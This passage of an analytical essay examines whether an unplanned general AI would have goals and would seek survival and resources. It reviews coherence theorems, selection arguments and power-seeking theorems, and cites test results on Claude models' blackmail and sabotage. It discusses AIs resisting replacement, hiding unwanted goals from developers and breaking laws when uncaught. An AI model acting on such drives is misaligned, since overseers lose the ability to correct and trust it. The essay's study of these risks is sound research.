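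If this explanation is right, a language model has learned to play many characters and the situation influences which one it plays, so neither concern nor indifference is its default. Novelists who wrote about murderous computers influenced real AI systems without intending to, and so did everyone who has written about kindness. But the improvement that Anthropic measured came from stories its researchers had made for the purpose, so it's evidence about designed concern.

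### How far trained concern carries over

Kutasov and colleagues also compared ways of teaching good behaviour directly. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in fictional scenarios that tested for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
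| Similar examples that also discuss the ethics of the choice | about 3% |
| A larger set of examples with ethical reasoning | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice worked as well as the larger set of examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text, although it looked much less like the tests, because in the advice a person faces the dilemma and the AI only comments. The model trained on it also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on close copies of the tests carried over less well to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

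Chen and colleagues found further signs that the benefits of good training can extend beyond the setting it was developed in. Their AI agents developed methods for reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour, and the best of these also worked on a test the agents hadn't used during development, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Lindsey, who works on the same problem at Anthropic, was less optimistic in December 2026. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the better results, because Kutasov and colleagues reported the methods that worked best after many attempts, while Lindsey described what usually happens. Kutasov and colleagues also found that, even after their best training, models still gave different answers when asked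 what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think.

Even so, present systems often behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, the researcher evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" and would probably trust Claude 3 Opus's considered values over a typical person's. But evhub remains very worried about future models. Kutasov and colleagues likewise say that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, and that their tests can't rule out situations in which Claude would do serious harm.

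The gap found in Claude 4's training is relevant to a general AI that arrives sooner than its makers intended. Such a system would probably have some concern for people, because companies routinely give their models safety training, but they would have designed that training for a less capable system. Safety training based on chat was good enough while people mostly chatted with Claude, but not once the model could act on its own. A company that didn't know its new model was a general AI would have little reason to look for another such gap.

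## Whether an unplanned system would have goals of its own

A pocket calculator has no concern for people, but nobody fears it, because it isn't trying to achieve anything. Premise 3 is that an unplanned general AI, unlike a calculator, would have goals. Without goals, it could still make harmful mistakes or help a user do harm, but it would have no reason to gather resources or to stop people from switching it off.

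### Degrees of goal-directedness

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) calls a system *goal-directed* if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Systems can be more or less goal-directed, and one way to compare them is to put an obstacle in their way.

| System | Outcome | Response to an obstacle | How far it looks ahead |
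|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A room at 20°C | Leaves the heating on if someone opens a window | Not at all |
| Chess program | A won game | Finds another move if the opponent defends well | Some moves |
| Language model in a chat | A suitable reply | Tries a different answer if the user complains | One conversation |
| Agent organising a conference | A conference in June | Books another hall if the first one cancels | Months |

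A chess program is very good at getting round obstacles on the board, but it would do nothing to stop someone from unplugging it. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich write in *The Selfish Machine?* that such a program has no conception of what it is, how people trained it or how it affects the world. AI researchers call this knowledge *situational awareness*.

Language models are harder to classify. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, by Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes them as having only the goals that users give them. They are idle between prompts, and their weights stay the same after training. A language model takes no steps to keep itself running, unlike a thirsty animal, which will travel a long way to find water.

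This is a fair description of a chatbot, but a model with no lasting goal can be part of a system that has one. The language agent that ran for office in Smallville is an example of such a system.

A goal that a user gives a system is different from a goal of the system's own. Suppose an agent is booking halls for a conference and the organiser cancels the event. If the agent stops work, it was pursuing the organiser's goal, but if it goes on booking halls, it has a goal of its own, whether or not anyone meant it to.

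### From self-improvement to a single score

Omohundro argued that an AI able to improve itself would end up with clear goals even if it started with muddled ones. Its first goals might be buried in complicated code. If it could foresee that later versions would keep changing themselves, it would have a reason to spell those goals out so that the later versions kept serving them. It would also have to settle conflicts between goals, as a robot meant to play both chess and checkers has to decide which to play now. A *utility function* settles such conflicts by giving every outcome a number.

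Omohundro then argued that an AI would come to behave like an expected-utility maximizer, because any other way of choosing could lose it resources for nothing. In his example, someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose a robot with these preferences is in Memphis with $100 and will pay a dollar to move to any city it likes better:

1. It pays a dollar to go from Memphis to Chicago and has $99.
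2. It pays a dollar to go from Chicago to New York and has $98.
3. It pays a dollar to go from New York to Memphis and has $97.

The robot is back where it began but has lost three dollars. Its preferences haven't changed, so the ticket seller can repeat the cycle until the robot runs out of money. Economists call this a *money pump*.

A robot that gave each city a number couldn't lose money this way. If Memphis has a higher number than New York, and New York a higher one than Chicago, then Memphis has a higher number than Chicago, so the robot would refuse the first trip. Omohundro thought markets and evolution tend to remove circular preferences, but only where a competitor is already exploiting them. A self-improving AI could search its own program for weaknesses that nobody had found yet, and remove them if doing so didn't take too many resources.

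The example shows that circular preferences can make an agent lose money, and so do worse by its own standards, if it pays for every swap and someone offers the swaps in the right order. But it starts with a robot that already prefers some cities to others. A program with no preferences about cities wouldn't buy a ticket. At most, then, the argument explains how an AI with inconsistent goals might come to have consistent ones, not how a system without goals would acquire any.

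### Can an agent avoid losses without maximizing?

Omohundro relied on a theorem named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent's choices fit expected-utility maximization if, and only if, its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the agent prefers one or values both exactly equally.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
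- **Independence.** If it prefers tea to coffee, it also prefers a 50 percent chance of tea to a 50 percent chance of coffee, when it gets water otherwise in both cases.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is small enough, and keep B when the risk is large enough.

Omohundro's conclusion also requires showing that an agent would lose money by breaking any of the four conditions, which is not part of the theorem. The money pump with three cities shows this for one way of breaking transitivity.

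Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argued that nobody has proved that an agent needs complete preferences to avoid choosing a strategy that is clearly worse than another available to it. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them equally. Suppose someone offers you either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer either. If you valued them equally, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose it, just as you would choose eleven dollars over ten, but for many people the dollar wouldn't decide the matter. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. It can't be represented by giving each option a single number, because if the egg and the album had the same number, the egg plus a dollar would have a higher one.

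An agent with such a gap might still lose money. It starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. It has no objection to either swap, but it ends up a dollar worse off. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything it likes less than something it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule can still take the album, but it will then refuse the egg alone, because it has already turned down the egg with a dollar.

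Thornley showed that this rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are not circular and the agent knows which trades are coming and can think ahead. The rule protects the agent from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences, even though the agent is not an expected-utility maximizer.

One critic replied that, by Thornley's standard, there would be no impossibility theorems about voting either, since those also rest on assumptions. Thornley answered that he had only used other writers' definition of a "coherence theorem". This dispute is mostly about terminology, and the egg and the album are a problem for Omohundro's argument either way. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, johnswentworth (2024) later offered a theorem for a simplified world in which every action has one certain result and only the final state matters, conditions that most real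 decisions don't meet.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, is less troubled by completeness, which he suspects is defensible if the aim is only to predict what an AI will do. He instead finds a gap in the argument at continuity. An agent that violates this condition might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some disaster, and the same amount to avoid a 1 percent risk or a one-in-a-billion risk. These payments may look foolish, but they aren't a guaranteed loss because each one removes some risk.

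Bales also doubts that a capable AI would bother to remove every weakness of this kind. Company boards face ruthless competition and usually decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every member is consistent. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

- Alice: Z, X, Y
- Bob: X, Y, Z
- Carol: Y, Z, X

Two of the board's three members prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. In theory, someone could run a money pump on the board. Companies keep voting anyway, presumably because such cycles seldom do them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

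An AI might be in the same position. To run a money pump on it, someone would have to know its preferences and own the things it wanted in trade. Lying would usually be easier, and it works just as well on an agent with perfectly consistent preferences. Consistency also takes a lot of computing, and engineers could spend the same effort on teaching the AI about finance or fraud. Greater intelligence may even make consistency harder, because a more intelligent agent can have more detailed preferences. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to meeting the conditions than people do.

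His last objection is that "this AI maximizes expected utility" predicts nothing by itself. Suppose someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. We could call this a money pump, or we could say that the person most wants a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. With enough freedom to choose the utilities, we can describe any behaviour as maximizing utility, even a stone lying still. To predict danger, we need to know what kinds of outcome the AI values, and the theorem doesn't specify them.

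Bales still accepts a weaker claim. He thinks pressure to be competent will probably make AIs somewhat more like expected-utility maximizers than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they often meet or where others are likely to exploit them. Grace likewise argued, against the AI researcher Rohin Shah and others, that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. This is a much weaker claim than Omohundro's, and the force itself could be weak. It can also act only on preferences the AI already has, so premise 3 still depends on the AI getting goals from somewhere else.

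### Many values or one

Heylighen objects to the idea of a capable agent with one overriding goal. Evolution gave animals many separate ways of telling good from bad, such as pain, hunger, fear and a dislike of bitter tastes. Nothing in an animal adds these up into one score. Each responds to its own kind of situation, and whichever is most urgent takes over. A person walking in the woods may be thinking about lunch until a twig cracks nearby and fear takes over. People also want different things at different times, as when someone on a diet eats freely while hungry and remembers the diet once the hunger has passed.

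Heylighen thinks this inconsistency helps people cope with a world they can't predict. One value keeps another from being taken to extremes, and when things change, people can act on a value they had previously given less weight. In his view, an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would lack this flexibility and would be less intelligent as a result.

Heylighen supports this with the *frame problem*, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and possible events are relevant to a decision. Chess has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and he takes a game to last about 60 turns, which gives 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible games. That is more than the number of particles in the universe. Real life has far more possibilities than chess, so no agent could check every plan to see which one yields the most paperclips. It needs a way to select what is worth considering, and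 people and animals use their many values to do this. Heylighen says language models pick up similar values from human writing. He thinks there is no chance that a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible would propose using people as raw material.

Heylighen's arithmetic rules out an agent that examines every possibility, but an agent can pursue a single goal without doing that. Chess programs look a few moves ahead instead of examining 10^88 games, estimate how good each position is, and beat every human player with winning as their only goal. Heylighen answers that such shortcuts work for one kind of problem and may not carry over to others. That may be true of a chess program's shortcuts, but a general AI would by definition be good at many kinds of problem. It might pursue one aim using thousands of rough rules about what is relevant, just as a businesswoman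 may have many skills and care mainly about profit.

An AI with many values would still have goals. People have many values, and they still plan for years, build up fortunes and destroy the habitats of other species. Value pluralism makes the single-minded paperclip maximizer a poor model of a trained AI and gives some reason to expect less extreme behaviour. How much safer people would be depends on whether the AI's values included concern for them.

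### Selection without a plan

Even if nobody gave AIs goals and no AI tidied up its own, some might come to act as if they wanted to survive, simply because the ones that didn't had disappeared. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes this argument. Natural selection doesn't need genes or living things. It needs three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

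- **Variation.** The members of a population differ. Companies will adapt AIs to different jobs, with different goals and different limits on what they may do.
- **Retention.** Later members resemble earlier ones. Developers build new AIs from old ones, or at least reuse their designs and training data.
- **Differential success.** Some kinds spread more than others. Customers buy the AIs that work best, and competitors imitate them.

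Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Microsoft's next browser used the same underlying technology as Chrome. The features that attracted users spread even though browsers have no goals.

He expects some of the features that spread among AIs to be dangerous. He compares an AI that is easy to switch off with one that a company has built into so much of its daily work that switching it off would be very inconvenient. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 of each, and every year owners switch off 20 percent of the first kind and 10 percent of the second. After ten years, about 107 of the first kind and 349 of the second are left, so the share that is hard to remove has risen from half to about three-quarters, even if no AI planned this or knew that it could be switched off.

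Hendrycks calls such behaviour "selfish", meaning only that it helps an AI's design to spread at others' expense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his argument, adds that an AI that puts people out of work may behave selfishly in this sense without knowing what a human is. Such an AI would be completely indifferent to people, but its selfish behaviour would not prove that it had a goal. The hard-to-remove AIs in the example might be simple payroll programs that would do nothing to stop their owners from replacing them.

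Selection would produce real goals only if AIs that planned for their own survival spread faster than AIs that didn't. That can happen in principle, as it did with animals. The simulated agents at the Kempner Institute came to act as if they sought food, though no one rewarded them for it. But Hendrycks doesn't expect selection to produce a paperclip maximizer, because such an AI would waste effort on making paperclips and lose out to rivals with more sensible aims. He expects humans to gradually lose influence to many competing AIs.

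### Breeding

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions but deny that this implies much. They argue that the conditions are a bare minimum, and that a process can meet them while being only slightly Darwinian. In typical biological evolution, changes are mostly small and random, offspring inherit from one or two parents, and nobody chooses which offspring survive. AI developers make large changes on purpose, borrow ideas freely from competitors, and decide which systems to release.

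The outcome of selection depends mostly on which traits are chosen. Dog breeding also has variation, inheritance and unequal success, but breeders have used it to make many dogs meek and obedient. Owners often prevent aggressive dogs from breeding or have them killed. If developers similarly drop AIs that deceive people or resist correction, selection could make AIs tamer with each generation.

Boudry and Friederich don't claim that breeding always makes animals safe. People have also bred fighting dogs, and an army might select AIs for how well they kill. In those cases, though, the result depends on what the breeder wants. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AIs "went feral", copying themselves and competing for computers and money without human supervision. Cats that choose their own mates are already partly feral in this sense, because people don't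 control their breeding.

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding in an appendix. People who build AIs in a competitive industry, he wrote, have to select whatever keeps them ahead of their rivals, so he sees little difference between their choices and natural selection. If one developer makes its AIs unselfish and they perform worse as a result, another can build selfish ones and take its customers. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition doesn't always work this way, because customers may want safety.

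An intelligent AI could also fool its breeder. A dog can't work out that its breeder wants gentle dogs and fake gentleness until it has had puppies, but an AI with situational awareness might do something similar. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI would try this, but point out that it would have to be selfish already, and Hendrycks's argument is supposed to explain how it becomes selfish. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, but it is less reassuring about AI in general, because flawed training could produce an AI with unwanted goals even without natural selection, and that AI could then hide them from its developers.

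### AIs competing in a market

Both sides appeal to markets, and aviation is Boudry and Friederich's best example. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer. Regulators investigate accidents, and passengers avoid airlines with bad safety records. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements that followed helped bankrupt it. Nuclear power has also become safer, although some early critics expected competition to lower its standards.

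In both industries, the danger is obvious once something goes wrong, and someone with power over the company cares about it. As with an unsafe airliner, customers would complain about an AI that ruined its owner's accounts or refused to let a newer version replace it, and they would stop buying it. The market should therefore select against such faults, much as dog breeders do.

Faults that benefit the customer, however, can spread. Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their AIs "don't break the law" and others telling theirs "don't get caught breaking the law". Suppose an honest purchasing agent earns its owner $100,000 a year, and one that breaks the law when it seems safe earns $110,000. If there is a 5 percent chance each year of a $100,000 fine, the dishonest agent still brings in $105,000 on average, so it will tend to spread. With a fine of $300,000, the average falls to $95,000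 and the honest agent does better. In this example, owners select which agents spread, and the legal penalties determine which kind they prefer.

Dependence is harder to prevent because it often comes with things customers like. When a company lets an AI handle its payroll, orders and customer records, the AI becomes more useful but also hard to remove. Such AIs can spread even if neither the company nor the developer makes a mistake.

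Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft. It has far more uses, so it can go wrong in more ways, and engineers don't understand well how trained systems work. They answer that farmers bred animals and crops for centuries without knowing about DNA. That is true, but some of the potatoes those farmers bred were poisonous. A market can select only for what buyers and regulators can notice, and a hidden goal that hardly ever affects an AI's work would not reduce its sales much.

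Competition seems likely to spread some bad behaviour, especially when the harm falls on other people. It is weaker evidence that an AI which started without goals would come to want to survive, because customers would have to keep choosing AIs with a slightly stronger tendency to preserve themselves, generation after generation, without anyone noticing and selecting against it.

### Agents built on purpose

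A much simpler way for companies to get AIs with goals is to train them to pursue goals. Many customers would pay more for an agent that organises a conference than for an assistant that can only explain how to do it. Boudry and Friederich also expect strong incentives to build agents with situational awareness, because such agents would be much more capable. For example, an agent that knows it can't sign contracts or that it forgets old messages will plan a conference better than one that doesn't know these things.

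This is the strongest support for premise 3. It does not rely on a theorem or on natural selection, and it relies very little on prediction, because companies already sell coding agents that work through long tasks and try something else when their first attempt fails.

A company that trains an agent intends it to have goals, so "accidental" describes the result less well. But the company may not plan which goals the agent ends up with, and that is still enough for premise 1.

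Premise 3 is less secure for a general AI that nobody planned to build, such as an enlarged chatbot that turns out more capable than its makers expected. The model might have no aim that outlasts a conversation. But any customer could build a language agent around it with a few lines of code and give it a task. The agent's goal would come from the customer, and the company that made the model might never learn that the agent existed.

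How long such a goal lasts also matters. Most tasks, such as fixing a bug or booking a hall, have an end. Bales contrasts these with a goal like winning chess games, with no limit on when, where or how many. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies towards open-ended tasks. A company whose AI has written good advertisements for a year may stop giving it detailed instructions and just ask for another campaign. Later it may tell the AI to find new ways to make money, and give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. The company has then chosen the goal, but it may have little idea how the AI is pursuing it.

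## Why very different goals call for survival and resources

A company that tells its AI to find new ways to make money hasn't asked it to stay in operation or to collect computers. Premise 4 is that the AI would have reason to do both anyway, and that most other goals would give it the same reason. If this is right, people could predict some of what an unplanned AI would do without knowing its goal.

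### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

Omohundro expected advanced AIs to protect themselves, gather resources and use them efficiently, improve themselves, turn their goals into a clear score, and guard that score against tampering. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be "present unless explicitly counteracted". In this sense, a car has a drive to the left if a bent axle pulls it that way. The car feels no urge to turn, and a driver who knows about the axle can keep it on the road.

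In 2012, Bostrom listed five subgoals: survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He counts a subgoal as convergent if reaching it would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations.

Suppose a machine's only goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach. It places no value on its own existence, but it can't keep counting if someone scraps it, so it has a reason to avoid being scrapped. Any goal that concerns the future gives an agent a similar reason to continue existing. For software, this needn't mean preserving a particular computer or copy. If an exact copy will go on counting, deleting the original doesn't hinder the goal.

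*Keeping one's goals.* If someone reprograms the machine to count shells, it will also stop counting sand, even though it survives. Bostrom therefore thinks that for software, keeping its goals is a more basic subgoal than survival. This applies only to final goals, since an agent will change its subgoals whenever it learns something useful. He also lists cases in which an agent might change its final goals. Trading partners who can inspect an agent's goals may refuse to deal with it until it makes keeping promises a final goal. An agent might drop part of a complicated goal because storing it takes more resources than that part is ever likely to justify. It might also have the goal of becoming a different kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.

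Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author go further in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals at all. Once the machine has switched to shells, it no longer has the goal that the switch frustrated, so it never fails to serve a goal it has at the time. This is a good objection to the claim that a rational agent *must* keep its goals. It is weaker as a prediction about expected-utility maximizers, which, as Häggström pointed out, judge a new goal by their current one.

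*Better thinking.* More intelligent and better-informed agents make better decisions. Suppose one of two beaches has twice as much sand as the other, but the machine doesn't know which. It can expect 1.5 times the smaller amount if it picks at random, and twice the smaller amount if it finds out first. The information is worth the difference, but it would be worth nothing if it couldn't affect the choice. Thinking also uses resources, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may not need to know much itself. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

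Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials, but the agent has to weigh this against the time and resources needed to develop the technology and learn to use it. New technology can also hurt an agent if someone else uses it against that agent, as mechanical looms in factories hurt handloom weavers. Even a superintelligence with no rivals might not pursue some technologies, because it had no use for them or because they could threaten its own stability.

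Bostrom argues that a machine could have reason to keep acquiring resources even if it had no interest in status, which is often why people pursue wealth. With good enough technology, matter and energy can serve almost any project, and a machine could always use more of them for faster computing, spare copies or stronger defences. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use resources from elsewhere to plan better and to guard that region. It could collect them by launching a single probe that could build copies of itself. Bostrom adds that an agent might not find it worthwhile to collect more if it couldn't turn raw materials into anything useful, or if its rivals had already taken everything within reach.

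All five arguments are about what would be useful to have, so they require an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Whether an action promotes a goal depends partly on what it is compared with. Charging a half-full battery for an hour may help a chess robot win more games than standing idle would, but fewer than spending that hour playing chess.

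Useful things also aren't always worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow notes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents may pursue something useful without doing so to a catastrophic degree.

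### Keeping a choice open

A small calculation shows how random goals can favour one option over another. Suppose a factory robot will spend the rest of its working life making hinges, nails or screws. It can join the hinge line, where it will only ever make hinges, or go to a workshop where it can choose between nails and screws later. We don't know what it wants, so we give each product a random utility between 0 and 1, without favouring any of them. There are six possible rankings, all equally likely:

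- Hinges, nails, screws: the robot joins the hinge line.
- Hinges, screws, nails: it joins the hinge line.
- Nails, hinges, screws: it goes to the workshop.
- Nails, screws, hinges: it goes to the workshop.
- Screws, hinges, nails: it goes to the workshop.
- Screws, nails, hinges: it goes to the workshop.

The robot goes to the workshop with probability 4/6, or 2/3. If the workshop offered *n* products instead of two, each of the *n* + 1 products would be equally likely to be the robot's favourite, so it would choose the workshop with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 90 percent for nine products and 99 percent for ninety-nine.

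The same arithmetic applies to survival if we treat destruction as one outcome and continued operation as a choice among many. Staying in operation is then better for achieving most random goals, even though none of them includes a wish to survive.

The result holds only if the way we draw the goals makes every ranking of the outcomes equally likely and ties rare enough to ignore. The utilities don't have to lie between 0 and 1. If the robot's makers trained it to make hinges, and there is an 80 percent chance that it likes hinges best, it goes to the workshop only 20 percent of the time. The outcomes also have to be different from the robot's point of view. If nails and screws were so similar that the robot always valued them equally, the probability that it goes to the workshop would fall to 1/2.

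The robot also loses nothing by moving to the workshop in this example. Suppose instead that moving lowers its utility by 0.2. If the three utilities are independent and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance that it goes falls from 67 percent to about 47 percent. Most of these robots would still benefit from having more options, but fewer than half would give up that much utility to get them.

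### A universe of regions

Omohundro argued for his drives in words. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the claim about resources into a mathematical model:

1. The universe consists of separate regions, each in some state.
2. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there.
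3. Its actions change the state of the regions and can use up resources or produce new ones.
4. At the end, the agent gives each region's final state a score and adds up the scores. It follows whichever plan leads to the highest total.

An agent is indifferent to a region if the region's final state doesn't affect the agent's total utility. Suppose an agent cares only about the paperclips in a town and is indifferent to a nearby forest. It might still act in the forest if it could find what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a *cheap lunch* there, a series of actions that may need some resources to start but returns them all and produces more. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels can eventually produce more energy than it took to make them.

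If a cheap lunch in the forest uses only resources that the agent's best plan leaves unused, then at least one best plan includes taking that lunch, because doing so doesn't lower the agent's score. If the extra resources would also let the agent score higher in the town than it could without them, then *every* best plan includes taking something from the forest.

A little concern for the forest may not change this. Suppose the agent can score 100 points in the town without the forest's resources and 110 with them, and nothing that happens to the forest can change the agent's score by more than 5 points. Every optimal plan still uses the forest's resources. If they added only 3 points in the town, the theorem would no longer guarantee that the agent uses them.

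Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy universce in which every region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which permanently ruins it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose each region has four cells, the agent is indifferent to one region, and the other regions contain at least four 0s. Every optimal plan burns at least three of the four cells in the region it is indifferent to. If the agent cares about that region as well, it still changes the cells, turning them into 1s or burning them for energy, and at most one 0 remains.

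They say that their theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who finds Omohundro's argument obvious. Most of the conclusion comes from assuming that resources are easy to collect and useful for something. The model helps by making these assumptions explicit, so someone who doubts the conclusion can say which of them would fail. The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each action will do, and it can include rivals only if the agent can predict them. Survival is awkward to represent because the agent is outside the universe it acts on. Its death has to be added as a state after which its actions have no effect.

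### Most ways of assigning rewards

Survival is easier to study in the model Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a limited number of states and gets a reward that depends on its state. They measure its power in a state by how well it could do from there onwards, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has been permanently switched off can expect an average of 1/2. An agent that can settle in whichever of two rooms it prefers has more power, because it can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

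Turner and colleagues proved a result about most goals, without assuming a particular probability distribution over them, by swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent can switch itself off for good or enter a house and stay in either the library or the garden. If it gets 3 points a day for being off, 2 for the library and 1 for the garden, it switches itself off. But there are six ways to assign 3, 2 and 1 points to these states, and being off gets 3 points in only two of them. In the other four, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward should enter the house.

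The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose the futures behind a small door match some of the futures behind a large door, once we relabel the states. If an assignment of rewards makes the small door better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the large door better. Each assignment that favours the small door therefore has at least one counterpart that favours the large door. If the large door also leads to other futures that could be best, some assignments favour it and have no counterpart that favours the small door.

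Turner and colleagues proved a related result for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited time. Such agents tend not to end up in a given state if they could instead settle in several others. Being off is a single state that the agent can't leave, so most assignments of rewards make it better to stay on. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on one "game over" screen, but a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other situations. Most ways of rewarding these situations make it best to stay alive, even though most are nothing like the game's real scoring.

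The theorems apply to agents that always make the best possible choice in a world with a finite number of states, all of which they can observe. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to carry over to imperfect agents. They also suspected that agents that care about the distant future would tend to collect resources at the expense of others, but they didn't prove it.

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on swapped versions of them. The agent that gets 3 points for being off will switch itself off, no matter how many of the other assignments would have kept it on. The swapped versions matter only if training could easily have produced them instead, and the theorem does not cover training. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, noting that designers usually try to choose good rewards and that some assignments may be more likely than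 others in practice.

Thorstad also describes a case where the theorem gives a strange result. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. The agent can move freely within Dreamland, perhaps counting a different number of sheep in each state, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than the rest of the world, so the agent does best by going there under most assignments of rewards.

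If AIs would go to Dreamland, engineers could remove the danger by building one. If they wouldn't, presumably because all the ways of counting sheep are equally dull, then we can't infer much about what an agent will do from the number of states. The second answer is more believable, and it also weakens the argument about shutdown. As with the nails and screws, a count of options is informative only if the options differ in ways the agent cares about, but the theorem treats every state as equally likely to matter.

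### Three degrees of convergence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney proves results that don't depend on rewards at each step or on a special kind of world. His agents make a series of choices, with chance events in between, and care only about the final outcome. They are expected-utility maximizers with random utilities that meet three conditions:

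- Swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely set of utilities.
- No set of utilities is ruled out in advance.
- The agent is practically certain to care about something, so it doesn't value all outcomes equally.

The utilities don't have to be independent of one another. Tarsney calls a subgoal *weakly* convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to choose the option that serves the subgoal as to choose the alternative. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that option, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every way of drawing utilities that meets the three conditions.

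He then defines power as the range of gambles an agent can bring about, where a gamble assigns a probability to each outcome. One range can be wider than another in several senses, and the strength of the convergence depends on which sense is used.

| How option A gives more power than option B | What Tarsney proves about choosing A |
|---|---|
| Inclusion: A offers every gamble that B offers, and more | Strictly convergent, but not absolutely |
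| Interiority: A extends B's range in every direction | Absolutely convergent |
| Permuted inclusion: A offers a relabelled copy of B's gambles, and more | Only weakly convergent |

To illustrate inclusion, suppose option A leads to a choice of tea or coffee and option B leads only to tea. Half of all random agents prefer coffee and choose A. The other half prefer tea and can get it with either option, so they pick one at random. In total, three-quarters choose A.

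Interiority is more demanding. Suppose an agent can give any outcome it chooses a 60 percent chance, with the other outcomes equally likely to each other, and extra money would raise that chance to 70 percent. Every agent that isn't completely indifferent between the outcomes would want the money and would accept at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power may come close to being this widely useful, though few resources help with literally every aim.

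Permuted inclusion comes closest to what people usually mean by having more options, because it doesn't matter which outcomes the options lead to. But the extra options may be useless. Suppose a red ticket gives a 3/6 chance of tea, 2/6 of coffee and 1/6 of water. The holder of a blue ticket can choose between two gambles:

- 2/6 tea, 3/6 coffee, 1/6 water
- 1/6 tea, 4/6 coffee, 1/6 water

The blue ticket offers a copy of the red one with tea and coffee swapped, plus another gamble. Yet everyone who prefers tea takes the red ticket and everyone who prefers coffee takes the blue one, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either. The extra gamble improves the blue ticket only for people who would have chosen it anyway. Tarsney restores strict convergence with a fourth definition, in which A must extend the relabelled copy in every direction.

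These results support some of the subgoals on Bostrom's list. If an agent could survive, do nothing, and bring about the same future that would follow its destruction, then survival leaves open every outcome that destruction does, and usually more. Free information has a similar advantage, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. I. J. Good proved in the 1960s that free information never makes an expected-utility maximizer worse off.

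### Options that power can't rank

Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others. A person who joins the army may gain influence but lose the chance of a quiet life. Neither joining nor staying out leaves open everything the other does, so Tarsney's definitions may not rank them. He proved that, without further assumptions about an agent's goals, no definition of power can rank every pair of options in a way that always predicts which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

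His proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any outcome it chooses, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. The other option lets it raise one outcome to a chance of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. The better option depends on how hard the agent is to please:

| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
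|---|---|---|
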